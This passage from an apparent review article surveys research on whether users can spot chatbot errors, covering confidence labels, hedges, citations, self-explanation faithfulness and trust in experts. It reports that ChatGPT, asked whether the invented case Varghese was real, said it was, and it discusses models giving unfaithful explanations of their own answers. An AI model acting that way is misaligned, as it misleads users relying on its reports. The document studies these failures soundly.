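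None of these experiments followed people who used one chatbot for weeks, and longer experience may help more. In its review of earlier research, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that experienced or technically literate users judge a system's limits more accurately, while novices often trust the system too much or too little. It also reports that trust grows slowly and erodes quickly. Users could get better at judging what a chatbot can do in general without getting better at spotting one false sentence in a good answer.

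### Scrutiny in real conversations

Laboratory participants answer questions that somebody else chose, usually for small payments, whereas the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied come from people pursuing their own aims. The logs contain 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of the claims and recommendations they could have checked.

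That rate does not measure how often users caught errors, so it cannot be compared directly with the laboratory results. Biswas and Lin did not establish which answers were true, and users may have questioned many correct answers and accepted many false ones.

The effect of hedging in the logs can be compared with its effect in the laboratory. Biswas and Lin distinguish between checking, where a user asks for evidence or confirmation, and challenging, where a user disputes the answer or offers a correction. After answers with uncertain wording, the ratio of checking to carrying on was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to carrying on was 4% higher. These differences are small, given how strongly "I am not sure" affected people's estimates in the experiment.

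One reason may be that real chatbots hedge so often that users learn little from the hedges. In the logs, 62% of Grok's answers contained uncertain wording. A hedge might also lower someone's confidence without making them type anything. The features of an answer predicted the user's next move with an AUROC of only 0.55. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.59.

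Users questioned answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that errors are easier to discover in technical work, where a faulty command often fails as soon as someone runs it. The users may also differ. Yazan and colleagues found that whether someone verified an answer depended mainly on the user, and that some people always checked while others never did.

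The logs also allow a rough test of whether doubting one answer makes users warier of the next. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the following one, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the estimates ranged from 2.9 points less likely to 7.6 points more likely, depending on the method and conversation length.

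## What happens when uncertainty is shown to users

People who cannot spot a wrong answer by reading it might still do well if the chatbot showed how likely the answer was to be wrong. This information is useful only if it changes what they do, usually by helping them decide whether to check the answer.

### When an answer is worth checking

The trade-off described earlier, between the time a check takes and the time an error wastes, gives a general threshold. If an answer is correct with probability *p*, an error costs *L* minutes and a check that always finds it takes *c* minutes, the user should check when

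$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If checking an answer takes five minutes and an error would waste 60, checking saves time on average when the answer is less than about 92% likely to be right (1 − 5/60). An answer that is 85% likely to be right is therefore worth checking, because a user who skips the check would lose nine minutes on average.

Suppose a chatbot displays "high confidence" on every answer above 80%, and checking an answer takes five minutes. A user who would lose an hour to an error, and who skips the check on an 85% answer because of the label, loses nine minutes on average, four more than the check takes. Someone who would lose only 20 minutes to an error has a threshold of 75%. That person loses three minutes on average by skipping the check, so the same label leads to the right decision. The developer who sets the cut-off can't know how much time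 each user would lose to an error, so no cut-off suits everyone. A percentage lets people apply their own threshold, provided that it is calibrated and they understand it.

Few checks find every error. If the check found only half of them, the threshold for a 60-minute error would fall to about 83%, and the 85% answer would no longer be worth checking.

Even a good signal can be useless to a particular user. System B, from the earlier example, gives 60 of its 100 answers a score of 90% and the other 40 a score of 40%. Someone with a 92% threshold should check every answer, just as they should without the scores. Someone with a 75% threshold should check only the 40 lower-scored answers. That takes 200 minutes, and the six errors among the unchecked answers add another 120, for a total of 320. Without the scores, this person would do best to check everything, which takes 500 minutes. A general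 disclaimer doesn't help either person decide which answers to check, because it is the same on every answer.

Real users won't do this arithmetic, but it shows what an uncertainty signal has to achieve. People must understand it roughly as intended, it must lead them to check the answers that fall below their threshold, and the checking must improve their final decisions.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

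In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects, with signals such as "high confidence" or "85%".

All eight people wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence differently. If an answer with 20 claims had an 85% confidence score, their interpretations would have quite different implications.

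- Some took confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, which leaves a 15% chance of an error.
- Others took it as the share of the answer that is accurate, so three of the 20 claims would be false.
- It could also mean the share of the answer that comes from the cited source. The number would then reveal nothing about whether the source is right.
- One interviewee thought a very confident chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

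Several people switched between interpretations of the score during a single interview. Users have a strong reason to check an answer if they think three of its claims are false, but none if they think the chatbot has already verified it. Even a perfectly calibrated score could mislead them in either case.

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but some found percentages vague without an explanation of how the chatbot had calculated them. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as approximate but a figure such as 52% as precise. People who are less comfortable with numbers may misread percentages.

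In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly, nearly 95% said they checked some answers but not all. Only 14 people always checked, and 39 never did. Most often they looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or checked what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods, along with comparing several chatbots.

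The respondents' priorities fit the threshold fairly well. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes, where errors usually do less harm. However, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy, and the experiments on readers' judgement provide little support for that confidence.

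### A confidence label can matter as much as a real error

In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose five times too high.

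Many of the screenshots also had a signal under or within the answer: a text label, a more prominent label in its own speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how well the answer was supported. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence at random, so neither indicated whether the answer was right.

People rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. They rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. A random signal moved ratings by about 0.15, as much as a real error did. The two effects did not interact, so a wrong answer with high confidence should seem about as accurate as a right answer with low confidence. If the ratings are normally distributed, they separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than chance.

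The type of signal made little difference. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, received the lowest trust ratings, slightly but significantly below text labels and source icons.

Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. The differences between the signals disappeared, as one would expect, because a confidence score adds no information once someone knows whether the answer is right. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after an incorrect one.

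Trust dropped by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence signals and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that it may be better for chatbots to err towards low confidence. The evidence seems too weak to settle this, because people who saw high confidence generally had a better first impression of the chatbot, so their trust had more room to drop. Understating confidence would also put more warnings on correct answers.

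The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot. Participants couldn't open a source and didn't have to act on the answer, so the results can't show whether any of these signals leads people to check answers or make better decisions.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

One interviewee suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving one score for all of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested the idea with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could open the model's links or use a search panel before choosing yes or no.

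The researchers compared three ways of displaying uncertainty with a version that displayed none. The first used a bar to show the model's stated score for the whole answer. The second showed uncertainty in the reasoning steps, using a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third shaded single words red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for less likely words.

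| Uncertainty displayed | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words to show uncertainty made people agree with the AI more. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy did not improve. One possible reason is that people took unshaded words to be verified. Token probabilities can't verify a claim, because they only measure how likely the wording is.

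The diagram of reasoning steps made people check outside sources less often. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Some of the paper's click rates are inconsistent with each other, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without leaving the page. But accuracy did not improve, so the diagram was a poor substitute for looking things up. It also gave more arguments than the plain answer. One participant skipped verification because the AI had seemed to summarise all the key information, which is a reaction to the arguments rather than the percentages.

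None of the three displays changed accuracy significantly. The displays differed in both design and method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail. The researchers chose commonly used methods and did not select answers for which the scores were good. A display built on better scores might do more, but these results give reason to doubt that adding today's scores to a chatbot will help users.

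### Hedges

Plain words have done better in some experiments. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult medical questions to answer using any resource they liked. Most of them also saw answers based on responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and general for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). The hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right, as in the experiment with reworded explanations described earlier.

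| | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

(People without the AI never saw its answers, so for them "agreed" means that they reached the same conclusion by themselves.)

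First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, users answered fewer than half of the questions correctly when the AI was wrong, while people who had no AI answered 65% correctly.

The hedges were placed at random, so they couldn't show people which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more careful overall. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers with a hedge and 23% of those without one. Extra care like this helps when half of the answers are wrong.

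Users also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the general group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. A few people thought the hedges were there to make the AI seem human or to protect its owner from liability, which gives them little reason to check the answer.

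Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Some of the 32-point difference between the similar phrases "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be noise, since the figures move in steps of four points, which suggests that each phrase had only about 25 ratings. A developer who wants a phrase to convey 70% confidence would still have to test it on users.

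### Explanations and sources

Most chatbot answers come with supporting details, and many now come with links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested the effects of both on 308 people. They answered questions such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave them an answer, which was right half the time, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The table adds overall accuracy, calculated from the agreement rates.

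| Added to the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(With nothing added, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

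Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten percentage points, as a useful signal should. They had this effect even though people opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included any.

When the model gave an incorrect answer without an explanation, adding sources also raised people's average confidence in their final choice from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two thirds of those choices were still wrong.

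Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so other features of those three questions may have contributed. Still, a chatbot could help people by pointing out contradictions in its own answers. It would not have to estimate any probabilities, and users could see for themselves what was wrong.

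### Citations that add trust without adding support

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results on topics such as inflation and vaccines to 4,927 people representative of American adults. Adding references increased trust and willingness to share the answer, and invented or broken references did so about as much as valid ones.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, either because they found problems or because suspicious people are more likely to check.

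A citation can reassure people before anyone has confirmed that it supports the claim. Biswas and Lin distinguish between a phrase such as "according to the agency's official notice," which suggests that evidence exists, and a link, which lets the user inspect it. Neither establishes that the notice supports the claim.

Inspecting an answer for errors is also difficult. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people evaluated recommendations with supporting sources on the screen. Only one person noticed a factual error that contradicted a source. Six noticed when a recommendation broke a requirement in their instructions, so the main study used only errors of that kind.

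The main study tested clarifying questions, a possible remedy for the missing facts discussed earlier. Each of the 180 participants judged three recommendations, such as one for a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Two of the three broke a stated requirement. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the AI about their preferences. They then spent less time reviewing its recommendations than the other half and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were particularly likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the AI had asked about, even though their general trust in the AI was no higher. The questions did not concern the requirement that the AI then broke, so the AI could follow a user's preferences perfectly and still break the requirement. Zheng and colleagues suggest that being asked may make people feel understood, and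 that this feeling can carry over to parts of the answer it has no bearing on.

### How the signals compare

No experiment has compared all of these signals on the same task, so any ranking is tentative. The table lists the results side by side.

| Signal | Do people understand it? | Does it prompt checking? | Does it improve final decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | Most people get the gist, but similar phrases can have very different effects | Somewhat, when in the first person | Yes, with an AI that was wrong half the time |
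| Percentages | People give the number conflicting meanings | No clear effect | No gain for a score on the whole answer |
| Labels | People don't know the cut-off, which may not suit them anyway | Warren and colleagues did not measure this | Warren and colleagues did not measure this |
| Highlights | Reactions are mixed | No clear effect, or less engagement | No gain from shading single words |
| Sources | People see them as evidence, even when they are invented | About a quarter of answers with sources led to a click | Yes, with real and relevant sources |

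Li and Aral coloured parts of AI search results to show how certain the AI was. People who saw the highlighting trusted the results less than people who didn't, even when green marked the parts the AI was sure of and orange marked the doubtful ones. They also clicked less and spent less time on the results. If a warning lowers trust without leading people to check the answer, they may just give up on it, even when it is right.

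The best evidence is for showing sources and first-person hedges. Sources also let people find the right answer, whereas a hedge only gives them a reason to look for it. But in both experiments in which users made better decisions, half of the AI's answers were wrong. That error rate is much higher than most people would accept from a chatbot, and it makes warnings look more useful than they would be in ordinary use.

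### What warnings cost when the answer is right

The 2024 hedging experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without a hedge within each group. When the AI was wrong, a general hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 percentage points. When the AI was right, it lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7. If an AI is right with probability *a* and hedges at random, each hedge changes accuracy on average by

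$$15.2(1-a) - 11.7a$$

This is positive only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, every random hedge would cause a loss of about nine percentage points.

A better signal reduces the damage but may not eliminate it. Suppose the AI hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, like the detector in the earlier example. If it is right 90% of the time, hedges on wrong answers add 0.1 × 0.8 × 15.2, or 1.2 points, to overall accuracy, while hedges on right answers subtract 0.9 × 0.15 × 11.7, or 1.6 points. Users would therefore do slightly better without hedges. First-person hedges raised accuracy less on wrong answers (8.4 points) but lowered it by only three or four points on right ones, so their net benefit would be about 0.2 points.

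These estimates assume that people would react to rare, well-placed hedges as they did to frequent, random ones. People might instead learn to take rare hedges more seriously and check the answers more thoroughly. A hedge on a right answer would then mostly slow users down, because they would end up confirming the answer instead of abandoning it. The estimates also treat every error as equally harmful, but someone asking about a drug dose may accept several needless warnings to catch one dangerous mistake.

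### Helping people choose what to check

Long answers add another difficulty because people rarely have time to check everything a chatbot marks as doubtful. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to read long answers and highlight anything that seemed uncertain. Participants were suspicious of both very specific details and vague passages. One noticed that an object described as first detected in 1968 was also described as having been observed in 1054. Others had trouble deciding whether they were uncertain or how much of a sentence to highlight.

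Mei and colleagues built a system that lists the doubtful parts of an answer in order of priority. For each one, it gives information to help the user judge the problem and suggests what to do next. In a test, 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking verified answers more efficiently with this system than with plain confidence cues. They also directed their effort better and found the work less demanding.

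The study was small, and the system's designers tested it themselves. Such a list is also only as good as the scores used to rank it. If a model repeats the same false birthplace every time, that claim may end up at the bottom of the list, and a user who can check only a few claims would never reach it.

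## What would count as explaining a failure to a non-expert

A ranked list of doubtful claims can help people decide what to check without explaining why a chatbot makes mistakes. Whether they also need an explanation depends on what they want to know. Someone in the position of Mata's lawyers might ask any of four questions.

- Why do such systems fail? Training teaches a model what a citation looks like much better than it teaches which cases exist.
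- Why did this answer fail? Something about the request, the model and chance led ChatGPT to write *Varghese* instead of a real case or an admission that it had none. Only OpenAI could have examined the model's activations, and even those might not have revealed the cause.
- Will the next answer fail? A lawyer would need the error rate for similar requests, or a reliable score for the particular answer.
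- What should I do? Look up every case in a court database before citing it.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. The advice to look up every case works even for people who know nothing about language models. Someone who understands training perfectly still can't tell whether the next citation is real. A complete account of how *Varghese* arose might not help with that either, if the cause was a quirk of that conversation.

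### Five conditions

An explanation meant to help someone decide whether to use an answer should meet five conditions. One that meets only four can still fail to help them decide.

- It should be true of the system. People often compare a chatbot to an eager intern, which is easy to grasp and correctly suggests checking its work. But it also suggests that the chatbot will admit a mistake when someone asks. One of Mata's lawyers did ask whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.
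- It should be available before the user relies on the answer. The court's finding that the six opinions did not exist was true, specific and clear, but the lawyers had already filed them.
- It should be specific enough to separate cases. A general disclaimer is not, and a single striking example may not be either. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues reacted to an example of a hallucination by feeling insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me", including, presumably, the correct ones.
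- It should be understandable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, would mean to an everyday user.
- It should be usable. "The model is unreliable about facts that appear only once in its training text" is roughly true, specific and easy to follow. But users have no way of knowing how often a fact appears there.

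People with other purposes need less from an explanation. A judge considering sanctions or a developer repairing a model can use one that arrives after the harm is done.

### Testing the usual explanations

The table applies the conditions to six things people offer as explanations. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Explanation | Question it answers | True? | In time? | Separates cases? | Understandable? | Usable? |
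|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It predicts the next word" | Why such systems fail | Yes, but incomplete | Yes | No | Yes | Barely |
| "It was rewarded for guessing" | Why such systems fail | Probably, in part | Yes | No | Yes | A little |
| The tipping-point account | Whether and when a response will turn bad | Tested only on small open models | Not for chatbot users | In principle | Partly | No |
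| A confidence number | Whether this answer will fail | If calibrated | If displayed | If it discriminates | People disagree about its meaning | Yes, if they know what it means |
| A list of weak topics | Whether the next answer will fail | Until the model changes | Yes | Only by topic | Yes | Yes |
| The model's own account | Why this answer failed | Sometimes | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Sometimes |

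"It predicts the next word" is the most popular of these and one of the least informative. A model also predicts the next word when it correctly names the capital of France, so the description can't explain the difference between that answer and *Varghese*.

The claim that tests reward guessing is just as unspecific, but it supports one useful inference. If a chatbot almost never declines to answer, getting an answer is very weak evidence that the answer is reliable.

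Johnson and Huo stress that their tipping-point account needs only secondary-school mathematics, and they hope it will give policymakers and the public a firm basis for discussing AI's risks. But the image of attention that snaps could lead people to conclude that long conversations are dangerous, which their own analysis of chat logs does not support.

A confidence number gives no reasons, so many people wouldn't call it an explanation. Still, someone deciding whether to check an answer would find a good confidence number more useful than either of the popular accounts of why models fail. The number wouldn't help someone who wanted to know what had gone wrong.

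A list of weak topics comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but it may miss most of the errors. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a topic is worth teaching. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers on the topic divided by the number of right ones. Coverage is the topic's share of all the model's errors:

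$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors on the topic}}{\text{all errors}}$$

A topic counted as weak if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five weak skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who avoided that skill would still meet almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Two old models don't establish a trend, but lists of weak skills would plausibly become less useful as models improve, because developers are likely to fix the large, obvious weaknesses first.

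### A model's account of its own reasoning

Chatbots will explain almost any answer on request, and the explanation is prompt, specific and easy to read, but it may not be true. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. (This differs from faithful wording, discussed earlier, which concerns how sure an answer sounds.) A plausible explanation only has to convince people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's dependence on accidental patterns or unsupported evidence.

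Nobody can read a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation, so researchers need an indirect test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. The test has four steps.

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer.
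2. The researchers find a similar case that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

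$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, a gain of 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to about 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers contain some information that an outsider lacks.

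Some explanations in the same test were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed that principle would have expected it to continue again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

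These results are encouraging for explanations of judgements, where the model weighs several features of a case, but less informative about factual errors. A model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong diagnosis, and a model that invents a case name may have no criteria to report. Because the predictors were language models, people might benefit less from the explanations.

Other tests had mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer about it would change, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend within the Qwen family but no clear one among commercial models. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that reframing a situation could change a model's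 reports about itself, such as "I'm uncertain", while its functional state stayed the same. This is a reason to be careful with a chatbot's stated doubts as well as its stated reasons.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. Asking for an explanation may change the decision, and a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a changed answer could be random variation unrelated to whether the explanation was faithful. This objection seems fair for any single example, including the one about the car, but it is weaker against an average over 7,000 pairs. Random variation would make the new answers harder to predict, so it would tend to hide a gain rather than create one.

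### Relying on what one cannot check

Most users will never be able to examine a model or judge the research of people who have. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that everyone in a complex society is in this position about most things. Hardwig believed in relativity physics without being able to follow the mathematics, and thought this belief was rational. On this account, a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it.

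A layperson's reasons for believing a claim are about the expert who makes it, not the claim itself. For example, the layperson might know that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. One expert may also vouch for another, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist, but Hardwig insists that this chain must end with someone who has the evidence, no matter how many people pass the claim along.

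*Varghese* fails this requirement because no one had ever read the case. Many of a chatbot's other answers trace back to people who had evidence, since such people wrote much of the training text, but the user can't tell which ones. A real source solves this problem by identifying who examined the evidence.

Hardwig's argument also weakens the demand that users understand how a model works. Users can rely on research about invented citations without following it, as long as they understand its conclusion, that obscure citations are often false, and have good reasons to think that competent people tested it. They should therefore be able to understand what an explanation implies about reliability, but not necessarily the mechanism it describes.

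Hardwig also draws a stronger conclusion, that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient who reads up on a disease and makes their own diagnosis will usually do worse than one who defers to a doctor. This applies to chatbots only if there is some reason to count them as experts. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a question, not by whether their views are true. A system that searches court records before answering arguably makes a brief inquiry of this kind, but one that completes a citation from patterns in its training text does not, however often it is right.

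Laypeople also have to decide whom to defer to. When two experts disagree, a novice can't judge their evidence directly, but *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of indirect evidence, all of which are harder to use with a chatbot.

- The experts' arguments. A novice can notice which expert answers objections better, but language models argue fluently for false claims as well as true ones.
- Agreement from other experts. This counts for little if they all copied the same source, and different models often share errors.
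- Appraisals by people who know the field, such as degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalent is an independent test of the model.
- Interests and biases. The companies that describe their models' reliability also sell them.
- Past track record. Goldman thought this might be the best evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a result without understanding how the expert reached it. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

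Using this evidence well can take some expertise. A lawyer may know that a model scores highly on legal tests. But to judge whether those scores are any guide to its accuracy on obscure aviation cases, the lawyer has to know what the tests contained and how models tend to fail.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust in an AI system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a user's trust would change if the developers made the model worse at the task. If it would stay the same, the trust is unwarranted, even if every answer so far has been right. Trust based on a fluent style fails this test, because a worse model could write just as fluently. Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust: reasoning that people can observe and agree with, and behaviour that people can test. A chatbot's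 account of its reasoning can support the first kind of trust only as far as it reflects how the model reached its answer, so most users have to depend on tests of the model's behaviour.

### Can a track record replace a mechanism?

The history of aspirin offers some support for relying on behaviour alone. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors prescribed it and patients reasonably took it for headaches for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation.

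A convincing explanation of why something should work can also be a worse guide than a record of its results. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. But the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. An explanation of why a model ought to be reliable deserves similar suspicion until someone has counted the model's errors.

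A track record can therefore justify trust without a mechanism, but it has to be long enough. If a model gets a share *e* of its citations wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* citations in a row are all genuine is

$$(1-e)^n$$

Suppose a lawyer checks 20 citations and finds no mistakes. Even with an error rate of 14%, this would happen about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, the lawyer would have to check about 300 citations and find no mistakes.

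Chatbots also differ from medicines in several ways. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one. A drug trial specifies a condition, a dose and a group of patients, whereas a chatbot accepts any question, so it is often unclear which past answers the next one resembles. People with headaches can also tell whether the pain has gone, but someone who reads an invented citation notices nothing wrong. Chatbots are more like the heart drugs here, whose harm became clear only when researchers compared large groups of patients.

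Knowing a mechanism is most useful for judging which new cases a track record applies to. Once researchers knew what aspirin blocks, they could explain why it also makes people bleed more easily. Similarly, someone who knows that models tend to guess about rarely mentioned facts has a reason not to assume that a model with a perfect record on famous cases will be as reliable on obscure ones. This use is modest and requires only a rough account of the mechanism.

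### Does teaching people about failures help?

Puppart and Aru (2025) directly tested a general explanation of this kind in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that explained next-word prediction, showed examples of hallucinations and reasoning errors, and warned that ChatGPT's mistakes are unpredictable and sound confident. The students then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

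| | Accepted wrong solutions | Rejected correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 56% | 19% |
| Explanation of how ChatGPT works and fails | 49% | 37% |

The small drop in accepted errors could easily be chance, while the rise in rejected correct solutions was statistically significant. Overall, students who read the explanation made the right decision 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. The explanation seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell which solutions were wrong, as one would expect from an explanation that applies equally to every answer. With so few students, a modest benefit remains possible.

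The students could see ChatGPT's reasoning but still accepted wrong solutions. One solution concluded that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted it. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more correct ones.

A larger experiment found a narrow benefit from explaining how language models work. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), some of the 604 participants watched a video of less than five minutes about next-word prediction and attention. Everyone then answered factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI from the earlier study of explanations and sources. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contained a contradiction. Those who had watched the video agreed with Theta 75% of the time, almost exactly as often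 as those who had watched no video. But they agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups.

The video may have made people more alert to a flaw they could see on the screen. But in this experiment, correct answers contained contradictions as often as wrong ones, so noticing a contradiction did not help people identify errors. In an earlier study with the same videos, people who had learned how models work also felt more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video.

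Teaching people about a particular model's weaknesses has worked better. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions, taught them about its strengths and weaknesses, and then repeated the questions. Afterward, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail. People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and the others by 11.

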